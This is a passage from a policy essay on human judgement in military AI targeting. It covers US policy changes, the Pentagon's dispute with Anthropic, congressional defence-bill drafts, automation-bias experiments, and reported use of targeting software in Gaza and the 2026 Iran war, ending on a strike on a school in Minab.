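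The Pentagon has started to reorganise around these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The command will have a strong interest in how the directive defines an autonomous weapon, because that definition determines which of its drones need senior approval.

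### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

AI companies' terms of use also restricted the military, sometimes more strictly than the Pentagon's own rules did. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Such a clause prevents a company from prohibiting military uses that the law allows.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum, which the Associated Press article *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* explains (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, or to declare Anthropic a risk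 to the military supply chain. The company still refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, rather than the company that sells it. It said a commander in the middle of an operation can't negotiate with a supplier about what its terms allow. Officials also said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

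Anthropic replied that current AI was not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do with data the government can already buy. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said its two limits had not hindered any mission. It did not object to partly autonomous weapons or permanently rule out fully autonomous ones.

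The Pentagon has the better argument about who should make the rules, because a company is not accountable to voters and can change its terms whenever it likes. But "any lawful use" is only as protective as the law, and American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 allows them with senior approval. If the Pentagon really did not want weapons without human involvement, it could have banned them in the directive, which would have made Anthropic's limit on weapons largely unnecessary.

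NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. They must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system their missions depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, which let an agency keep a supplier. Biden's framework also allowed one-year waivers, but those let an agency skip a safety precaution.

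Part of this policy is reasonable, since an army that depends on software should not have to worry that the manufacturer will switch it off during a battle. But a company that states its limits before signing a contract poses a different problem, because the Pentagon can choose another supplier.

### Did the old rules slow useful work?

Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that previous administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that Biden's memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes faster adoption as a response to "surging demand" in national security agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) sums up the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed.

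This argument is plausible for the high-impact tier. Suppose an intelligence office wants to use a new model to check passenger lists for the names of suspected terrorists. Under the framework, it would have had to write an assessment, arrange realistic tests, find an independent reviewer where practicable, and train its analysts. If that took six months, a better model might have appeared and someone dangerous might have boarded a flight in the meantime. Officials who fear blame may also classify too many uses as high-impact, because they won't be blamed for unnecessary paperwork.

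Trump gave no example in NSPM-11 of a useful system that the rules had delayed. The framework allowed waivers for precautions that seriously obstructed critical operations, and agencies had only about 13 months to apply the precautions before he revoked them. The annual waiver counts could have provided some evidence of whether the rules were too strict, since agencies would probably have needed many waivers if they were.

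The argument is much weaker when applied to the nine prohibitions. Removing people from nuclear decisions or issuing AI-written intelligence reports without a warning seems unlikely to help an agency do useful work faster. The White House could have simplified the high-impact tier and kept the prohibitions.

Critics have concentrated on civil liberties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. That is somewhat unfair, since NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for preventing it. But it sets out few specific steps they must take, while the framework had several pages of them.

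### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could make some of these rules harder to revoke by putting them in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft with several sections on AI, including "Requirements for human oversight of use of force" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The text closely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and borrowed from one by Mark Kelly, another Democrat. The committee's Republican majority accepted it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the proposal to the Anthropic dispute and reported that the draft would also bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States.

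The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gave it more content. According to Liang, a system would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or shut it down;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets;
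- comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's own policy.

These requirements describe a human on the loop, so a weapon could meet all of them and still attack without anyone approving the target. The Senate draft's wording is still stronger than that of the 2023 directive. The directive requires a weapon's design to allow people to exercise judgement, while the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" it. If a commander never looked at the screen of a well-designed system, that could satisfy the directive's design rule but would probably violate the Senate's.

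The draft would also put the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, so the secretary could not abolish it by rewriting a directive. The draft would set criteria for testing the weapons, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of the office responsible by two-thirds. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. This would be the first outright statutory ban of its kind in the United States. It would apply only to the decision itself, whereas the framework rule that Trump revoked five days before the committee finished its draft also protected actions critical to "informing" the president. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons.

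The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the same bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would have told the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons. It would also have covered AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, including the planning tool in the major's strike. The updated policies would have to contain requirements for human involvement, testing and auditing, but the Pentagon would set them. The House draft therefore covered more kinds of software than the existing directive, but it was less specific than the Senate draft about what people must be able to do.

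Combining the two would produce a much stronger law than either alone. A program that lists targets would have to record why it chose each one, and the people who used the list would have to exercise judgement about it. The Pentagon might object that this would burden thousands of ordinary planning tools, so Congress would need to limit the rule to software that has a real influence on who or what gets attacked.

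The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on 4 June (Roll Call, 2026). On 23 July, Senate leaders withdrew a motion to start considering their own committee's version (BillTrack50, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but a comparison of the two chambers' bills still used the Senate committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

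The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a compromise text, followed on 8 December. It includes standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. It is unclear whether the negotiators kept the Senate's definition of human judgement, its ban on AI nuclear launch decisions or the House's language on decision-support software. If they dropped all three, the main American rule on human judgement in the use of force will remain a Pentagon directive that the president has ordered the secretary to rewrite.

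## How can a machine's advice take over a decision that remains formally human?

Even if Congress and the Pentagon keep every rule on human judgement, the people who apply those rules may decide very little. The major in the invented strike was free to reject the truck, but software had already found, labelled and ranked it. If officers approve almost every target the software selects this way, the software largely determines what the army attacks, even though a person authorises every strike.

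Several pressures can lead an army to let a machine's advice take over a decision that formally remains human. The army can introduce all of these pressures for sensible reasons and without changing its rules.

### What reaches the officer's screen

Software can settle much of a decision by directing a person's attention. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander facing a targeting screen full of buildings and heat signatures while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. An AI highlights one building, and the commander then considers whether to hit it, when they should be considering what to hit, if anything. The commander can reject the highlighted building but is unlikely to notice a better target in the next street.

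A rule that keeps a human in the loop therefore lets that person veto only what the software presents. In a warning centre, what the software leaves out could matter more than the alarms it raises. An officer in Petrov's job, who can question a false alarm, would not see a real launch that a program had discarded as noise.

Software can also narrow the options. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH 2, programs from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle-planning problems in an hour, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 per problem, more than any staff can compare during a battle, so a program would probably pick the three or four that the commander sees. If it ranks plans by speed and fuel, the commander may never see a slower plan that keeps the bombs away from a hospital.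 The commander still has a real choice, but only among plans that score well on criteria somebody else set months earlier.

### More decisions and less time for each

Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the Air Force programme, welcomed the number of solutions because it would let commanders carry out several attacks at once. Each attack needs a decision, so a faster system creates more decisions to make.

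In an example from *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), analysts working by hand might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law of war allows armies to attack such targets but does not require them to. In the past, armies left many alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not attack everything. Software removes much of that last limit, so destruction could grow enormously even if every strike were lawful and every target correctly labelled.

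Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and accepts that an army fighting an enemy it hates might do as much damage without the software. He discusses, as one remedy, a stricter rule for strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow it only against high-value targets. States would find it hard to agree on the number or on which targets qualify.

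An army can lengthen its list of targets without adding people to check them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting software, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army may reasonably see that as a saving, but it also leaves far fewer people in a position to notice a mistake.

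In a hypothetical example, twenty reviewers each work a ten-hour day. They have an average of 12 minutes for each recommendation on a quiet day, when the software sends them 1,000, and 72 seconds on a busy day, when it sends 10,000. One recommendation in ten is wrong each day, but the reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors when they have to hurry.

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
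| Time for each | 12 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations (10%) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 100 |
| Errors approved | 40 | 900 |

When the workload rises tenfold, the number of approved errors rises more than twentyfold. If the reviewers had still caught 60 per cent of the errors, they would have approved 400, so the other 500 result from the lack of time. The army would need 200 reviewers to give every recommendation 12 minutes again.

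The catch rates are assumptions, and a real unit might do better or worse. But the example shows how a commander could misread the results. A person approved every strike on both days, and the reviewers stopped more errors on the busy day (100) than on the quiet one (60). A report that listed only the errors caught would make the review look more effective on the busy day, when it was failing.

### Why officers may stop saying no

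Refusing a recommendation can become harder to defend than accepting it. Suppose software recommends a strike on a truck, with a confidence score of 88 per cent, and a major rejects the recommendation. If a rocket launcher fires on the brigade from the same road the next morning, investigators will find that the major overruled the software. If the major instead approves the strike and the truck turns out to be carrying a drilling rig, the major will have followed the procedure. An army can unintentionally add to this pressure, for example by requiring a written reason for each rejection but only a click for each approval.

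People also feel less responsible when they can share responsibility with a machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this "moral buffering", a way of avoiding guilt that may lead people to defer when they should not. Orders can also lead people to defer too much. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are at fault. The Army's training of Patriot crews before 2003 came close to teaching such excessive trust.

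However, officers can also face pressure to reject a machine's advice. Psychologists have consistently found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An officer who declines to bomb a house may therefore expect less criticism than one who bombs it and kills a family. Refusal is probably hardest in air defence, where people on the officer's own side may die if the machine was right.

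People may lose the ability to decide without the software. An analyst who spent years studying drone footage might recognise a drilling rig at a glance, but a successor who has only ever confirmed or rejected the software's labels might not, and would have little basis for rejecting a wrong one. Once the experienced analysts have left, the army can no longer easily switch the system off, even if its reviewers remain free to reject any single recommendation.

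French Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on transforming its forces, said that users must stay able to criticise what AI shows them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes him and reports "scant evidence" that the Pentagon is trying to keep its users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affects them. A former senior military official suggested that the urgency of deployment was the reason. These are warnings rather than measurements, and without monitoring nobody will know how fast users' skills are fading.

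### Why a low override rate proves little

The rate at which reviewers reject the software's advice is a much less informative measure of their effectiveness than it looks, though an army may cite it to show that its reviewers are effective, or a critic to show that they are not.

Suppose reviewers reject 100 of 10,000 recommendations, or 1 per cent, and every rejection is correct. If the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time, it made 200 errors, and the reviewers caught half of them and approved the other 100. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it made 1,000 errors, and they caught a tenth, as on the busy day, and approved the other 900.

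A low override rate may mean that the software is usually right or that reviewers are approving its mistakes. Finding out which requires knowing how often the software is wrong, which means checking some of the approved recommendations against better evidence. A high override rate does not prove that reviewers are catching errors either. Reviewers who reject 10 per cent of recommendations may have caught every error, or they may have rejected only good recommendations and approved every bad one.

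A falling rate is just as ambiguous. It might mean that engineers have improved the software, or that reviewers have stopped checking its advice. Both could happen together, because earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias among people whose aid was always highly accurate than among people whose aid varied in accuracy. Users may therefore catch a smaller share of the software's errors as it improves.

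### Students and pilots who followed wrong prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. They had 80 students use a simple flight simulator, in which they had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, watch a map and several gauges, and press the right button whenever something happened. Half of the students had a computer that told them when to act. The researchers told this group that the computer could make mistakes but the gauges were always right.

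Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which some students worked with a computer that prompted them and others worked without it. When a prompt was wrong, students obeyed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. When the computer failed to mention an event, they missed the event 41 per cent of the time, while students without the computer missed only 3 per cent of the same events. In a related trial in a more realistic simulator, almost all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs to check. The pilots said afterwards that the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

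*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same student experiment in more detail. The computer missed six events out of 100 and gave wrong prompts on another six. Only one student resisted all six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter obeyed every one. On average, the students believed that the computer announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so they did not obey because they thought it was perfect. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little to protect them from those mistakes.

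Yet the students with the computer did better overall, because it was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for the others. An air force that looked only at the average would adopt the computer, and might be right to do so. But states reserve decisions for people partly so that someone will notice when the machine is wrong, and the students with the computer did far worse in those cases.

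Skitka also tested remedies on another 144 students. Students made no fewer errors when they had a second crew member, saw the word "Verify" beside each prompt, or were told that they must check. Those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it obeyed fewer wrong prompts (2.6 out of 6, compared with 3.8 after normal training), but they missed just as many events that the computer had not flagged. The second crew member also had to solve multiplication problems, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more. Even so, an army should not assume that a second signature or a warning label will fix the problem.

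### Experiments with military tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task and a much larger sample. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, saw a series of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

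People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among those with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is plausible, but a changed answer is not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both of the study's factual questions about it correctly.

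Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to think military personnel would do this task differently. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption by giving the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. By either measure the cadets made this mistake about half as often as the civilians. The cadets' training may be the reason, though the researchers say they cannot prove it.

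Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1 per cent, and treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a reliable machine. The figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as if it included every easier round with AI advice, so many of the "rejections" may come from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

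Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a detailed replica of a military decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice.

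This is important evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. Shereshevsky's complaint that legal scholars have repeated that assumption without testing it seems fair. But the main comparison was between trust in software and trust in people, and an officer can trust a program less than a colleague and still approve most of its wrong recommendations. Explanations that make officers more willing to approve strikes help only if the strikes are sound.

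Dobos and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to protect a patrol with a remotely operated gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and had to decide whether to shoot a person who might be carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

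These results may conflict less than they seem to. The Australian cadets could see the person and the object themselves. Skitka's students had to take their attention off the joystick to check a gauge, and most of them often didn't. People may rely on a machine mainly when checking it takes effort they can't spare. If so, the major, who saw only a label and a score, was in a worse position than the cadets, however good the major's training.

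### What the samples cannot show

Students, cadets and survey respondents know that nobody will die if they are wrong. They also take part for minutes or hours, whereas a reviewer in a war may work with the same system for months, tired and under a commander who wants more targets. Some of these differences might make real officers more careful and others less, so the laboratory results could be too high or too low.

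The advice was also unrealistic in some of the experiments. Software that is wrong half the time, as in the aircraft studies, gives people little reason to stop checking it. People might find it much harder to question a system that has been right 200 times in a row. The West Point study also could not measure whether cadets would miss something the AI failed to mention, a mistake that Skitka's students made far more often with the computer than without it.

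Experienced officers might behave differently from cadets. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to study what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey did not test whether they catch its errors.

Above all, most of these experiments give one person one piece of advice and record the response. They do not test what happens when software has already removed the better options, when the list grows tenfold, or when the people who could do the work by hand have retired. Even if officers resist automation bias, these conditions could leave them with little to decide.

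### Rules that assume oversight works

Civilian governments face the same problem when officials use algorithms to decide on bail, benefits or child protection. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

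Green argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign each one. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges who overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants often did so to the defendants' disadvantage. The policies that called for "meaningful" oversight did not define it.

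Military reservations have similar weaknesses. A click can satisfy a requirement for "a human in the loop", just as it can satisfy the bans on solely automated decisions. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" relies on discretion, and "meaningful human control" still has no agreed definition. Green worries more that requiring oversight makes people comfortable with a system they would otherwise reject, and lets agencies and suppliers blame a junior employee (the major, in the invented strike) when it fails.

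Green cites an encouraging case. An evaluation of a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff had overridden many of the algorithm's errors. He wants governments to keep using human judgement and would not ban algorithms outright. But before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its form of human oversight works and publish the evidence for public approval. A defence ministry would have trouble publishing such evidence, but it could still require its own staff to produce it.

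### The case for decision support

People often judge poorly without software and may judge better with it. The Vincennes crew might have spared Flight 655 if they had trusted the accurate data on their computers. An army that refuses good software in order to protect human judgement may kill more civilians.

The US Air Force has some evidence that software can plan better than people. In a later experiment, DASH 3, AI systems took under a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel and routes, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people.

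The comparison somewhat favors the machines because it sets the best system against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that in DASH 2, AI planned attacks about 400 times faster than people, but not all of its plans were viable. A viable plan can also be unwise or illegal. Still, a gap of 97 to 48 is large, and human planners who are wrong half the time are a weak safeguard.

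Fast software can also give people more time to think. Suppose a commander has 20 minutes to respond to an attack, and the staff need 19 of them to write a plan. That leaves one minute to question it. If software writes the plan in one minute, the commander has 19 minutes to question the plan's assumptions, look at the footage and consider doing nothing, which would make the decision more human than it was when the staff wrote the plan.

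The commander gets that benefit only by spending the saved time on the same decision. An army under pressure may prefer to make twenty decisions in those 20 minutes, and Ohlund's hope of running several attacks at once suggests such a preference. The same software could strengthen a commander's judgement in one unit and replace it in another, depending on how many decisions each unit expects its people to make.

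### When a score counts as the decision

A European court has dealt with a civilian version of this problem. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A German court asked the European court whether SCHUFA's score could itself be such a decision, even though the bank granted or refused the loan.

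In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that a credit score counts as an automated decision if clients such as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit, in the words of the court's press release. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), which covers constitutional law, the difficult question was whether a score is a decision. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads to a refusal in almost every case.

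The judges thus based their ruling on what determined the outcome rather than on the formal division of labour. If they had counted only the bank's final step, an agency could have avoided the rule by leaving that step to someone else. By the same reasoning, a court considering the invented strike would ask how much the label, the score and the ranking determined, and not only who clicked "approve". If majors in that army almost never depart from the list, the recommendation might count as the decision. The court would still have to find out why they agree with it, because careful reviewers of a very accurate system would also approve nearly everything.

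This ruling could not be used to challenge a military target list. The judges interpreted one article of the GDPR, which does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The regulation also covers only the processing of people's personal data, so it would not apply to a target such as a truck. The United States, Russia and China set their own rules for their armed forces. A defence ministry could voluntarily adopt the court's test and treat a recommendation as the decision whenever its officers give it a determining role, but the ruling does not require this.

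## What happened to human approval of targets in recent wars?

Israel's military says people approved the targets it attacked in Gaza, and an American admiral has said the same about the war on Iran. In Ukraine, drone manufacturers say they always leave the final decision to a person. These statements could all be true, because approving a target can mean studying it for a week or glancing at it for 20 seconds. Journalists, officers and investigators have since described what some of the people approving targets had to check and how long they had.

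### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published an account of its targeting rules in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF (2024) requires a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then weighs the strike's expected military advantage against its expected harm to civilians and decides whether to attack. Analysts may use software, but its output may never be the only basis for choosing a target.

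The dispute is about two decision-support programs: Habsora, or the Gospel, which deals with buildings and other objects, and Lavender, which deals with people. Habsora, which the IDF first used in an operation in 2021, combines data from many sources and suggests objects for an analyst to examine.

Much of the public evidence about how officers used these programs comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its reporter Yuval Abraham. The magazine's November 2023 article *‘A mass assassination factory’*, based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, reported that the Gospel could generate targets "almost automatically". The IDF said it bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war, but it is unclear how many of them the Gospel suggested.

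Abraham's report on Lavender followed in April 2024 and drew on six unnamed intelligence officers, according to The Cove. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant each person matched. Fortune (2024) reported that the resulting list contained as many as 37,000 people at one point, but could not verify the officers' claims. In a later interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said the army chose an arbitrary cut-off and treated everyone who scored above it as a militant.

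Early in the war, the army gave "sweeping approval" for officers to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence, according to a copy of the April report in the AI Incident Database. One officer usually spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Another, quoted by Common Dreams, said a human had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

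The officers knew that Lavender made mistakes. Before the army approved its wide use, intelligence staff checked a random sample of its results and concluded that it was right 90 per cent of the time, Ynetnews reported. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were on the list by mistake.

Checking that a target was male would have caught few of those mistakes. It would have spared a woman, but not a man who worked in civil defence, and Fortune reports that the dataset behind Lavender included some civil defence workers. The check was also so quick that one officer, spending 20 seconds per person and working ten hours a day, could have gone through the entire list in three weeks.

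### What the Israeli military denies

The IDF has rejected most of this account. In April 2024 it told the Guardian, a British newspaper, that Lavender was "simply a database" and that the IDF used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The table compares the main claims.

| Question | Officers' account, as +972 reported it | IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did Lavender do? | Scored people by how likely they were to be militants | Organised existing intelligence about militants |
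| Was being listed enough to make someone a target? | Yes, after a check lasting seconds | No, an analyst had to verify the target independently |
| How many civilians could die in a strike on a junior militant? | Up to 20, under a general authorisation | No general figure, because commanders assessed each strike |

The IDF's denial that it uses AI for prediction is difficult to reconcile with its own description of the Gospel, which directs analysts to objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". By that description, the Gospel makes predictions about buildings, if not about people. The Conversation also notes that the head of an important Israeli intelligence unit had written a pseudonymous book setting out a vision of AI-powered warfare.

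The IDF's and the officers' accounts of target review conflict less than they seem to. The IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. An analyst could have been required to verify each target independently and still have spent 20 seconds on it. Other staff may also have vetted the targets afterwards, in which case the 20 seconds were only part of the review. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and leaves open whether this later vetting took place.

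A later Washington Post investigation gives some reason to doubt that the rest of the process made up for a hurried first check. According to a summary by Misbar (2025), reports to senior commanders often did not specify whether intelligence came from human analysts or AI. Commanders who didn't know the source could not give the software's suggestions extra scrutiny. The IDF's rule puts three people between a suggestion and a strike, but this offers little protection if all three rely on the same unchecked score.

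Senior Israeli officers had debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to the Jerusalem Post's account of the same investigation. The IDF told the Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate, as quoted in the NZ Herald. Human Rights Watch (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, saying they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

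Abraham also revealed an internal Israeli database that implied 83 per cent of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. This figure does not measure how often Lavender was wrong, because it also includes bystanders whom the army expected to kill along with a target.

If the officers are right, the army only nominally followed the rule that a person must approve each target, and it broke its stricter rule that an analyst must verify each target independently, although the "sweeping approval" suggests that senior officers allowed analysts to skip that verification. The officers' account of the first months is more convincing than the IDF's denial because it is specific and comes from several people who did the work, while the IDF has mainly restated its directives.

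Still, the officers are anonymous, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The army's orders about Lavender from the first weeks of the war would show what it required of analysts. The program's logs, if it kept any, could show how long analysts spent on each person, which evidence they opened and how often they rejected a target.

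### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer, reports that the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

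Maven combines intelligence from hundreds of sources. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to American officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude model worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Staff using Maven could plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduced hours or days of work to minutes.

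The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to software of this kind, so the assurance that people stayed in charge came from the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command. He said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle News. His assurance covers only the authorisation stage, and does not specify a minimum time for the approval or what the person has to check.

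A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer on each target if several teams worked at once. Fifty teams sharing the work equally, for example, would each have had 72 minutes per target. Planners had also prepared some of the targets in advance, perhaps years earlier. Calculating the actual review time would require knowing the number of teams, the number of targets already on file, and the time staff spent checking whether those files were still correct.

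Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, but he did not give a figure.

The average pace later fell to about 320 targets a day. By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper had told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted the designated targets. An army that can find targets this quickly may run out of them before it wins. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the number of strikes for progress in the war.

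The speed also protected American aircrews by getting warnings to them sooner. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Few people would want a human to approve each warning first, since a false one may only make a pilot turn away. Human approval matters more when choosing what to bomb, because a mistake can kill people who have nothing to do with the war.

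### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported 182.

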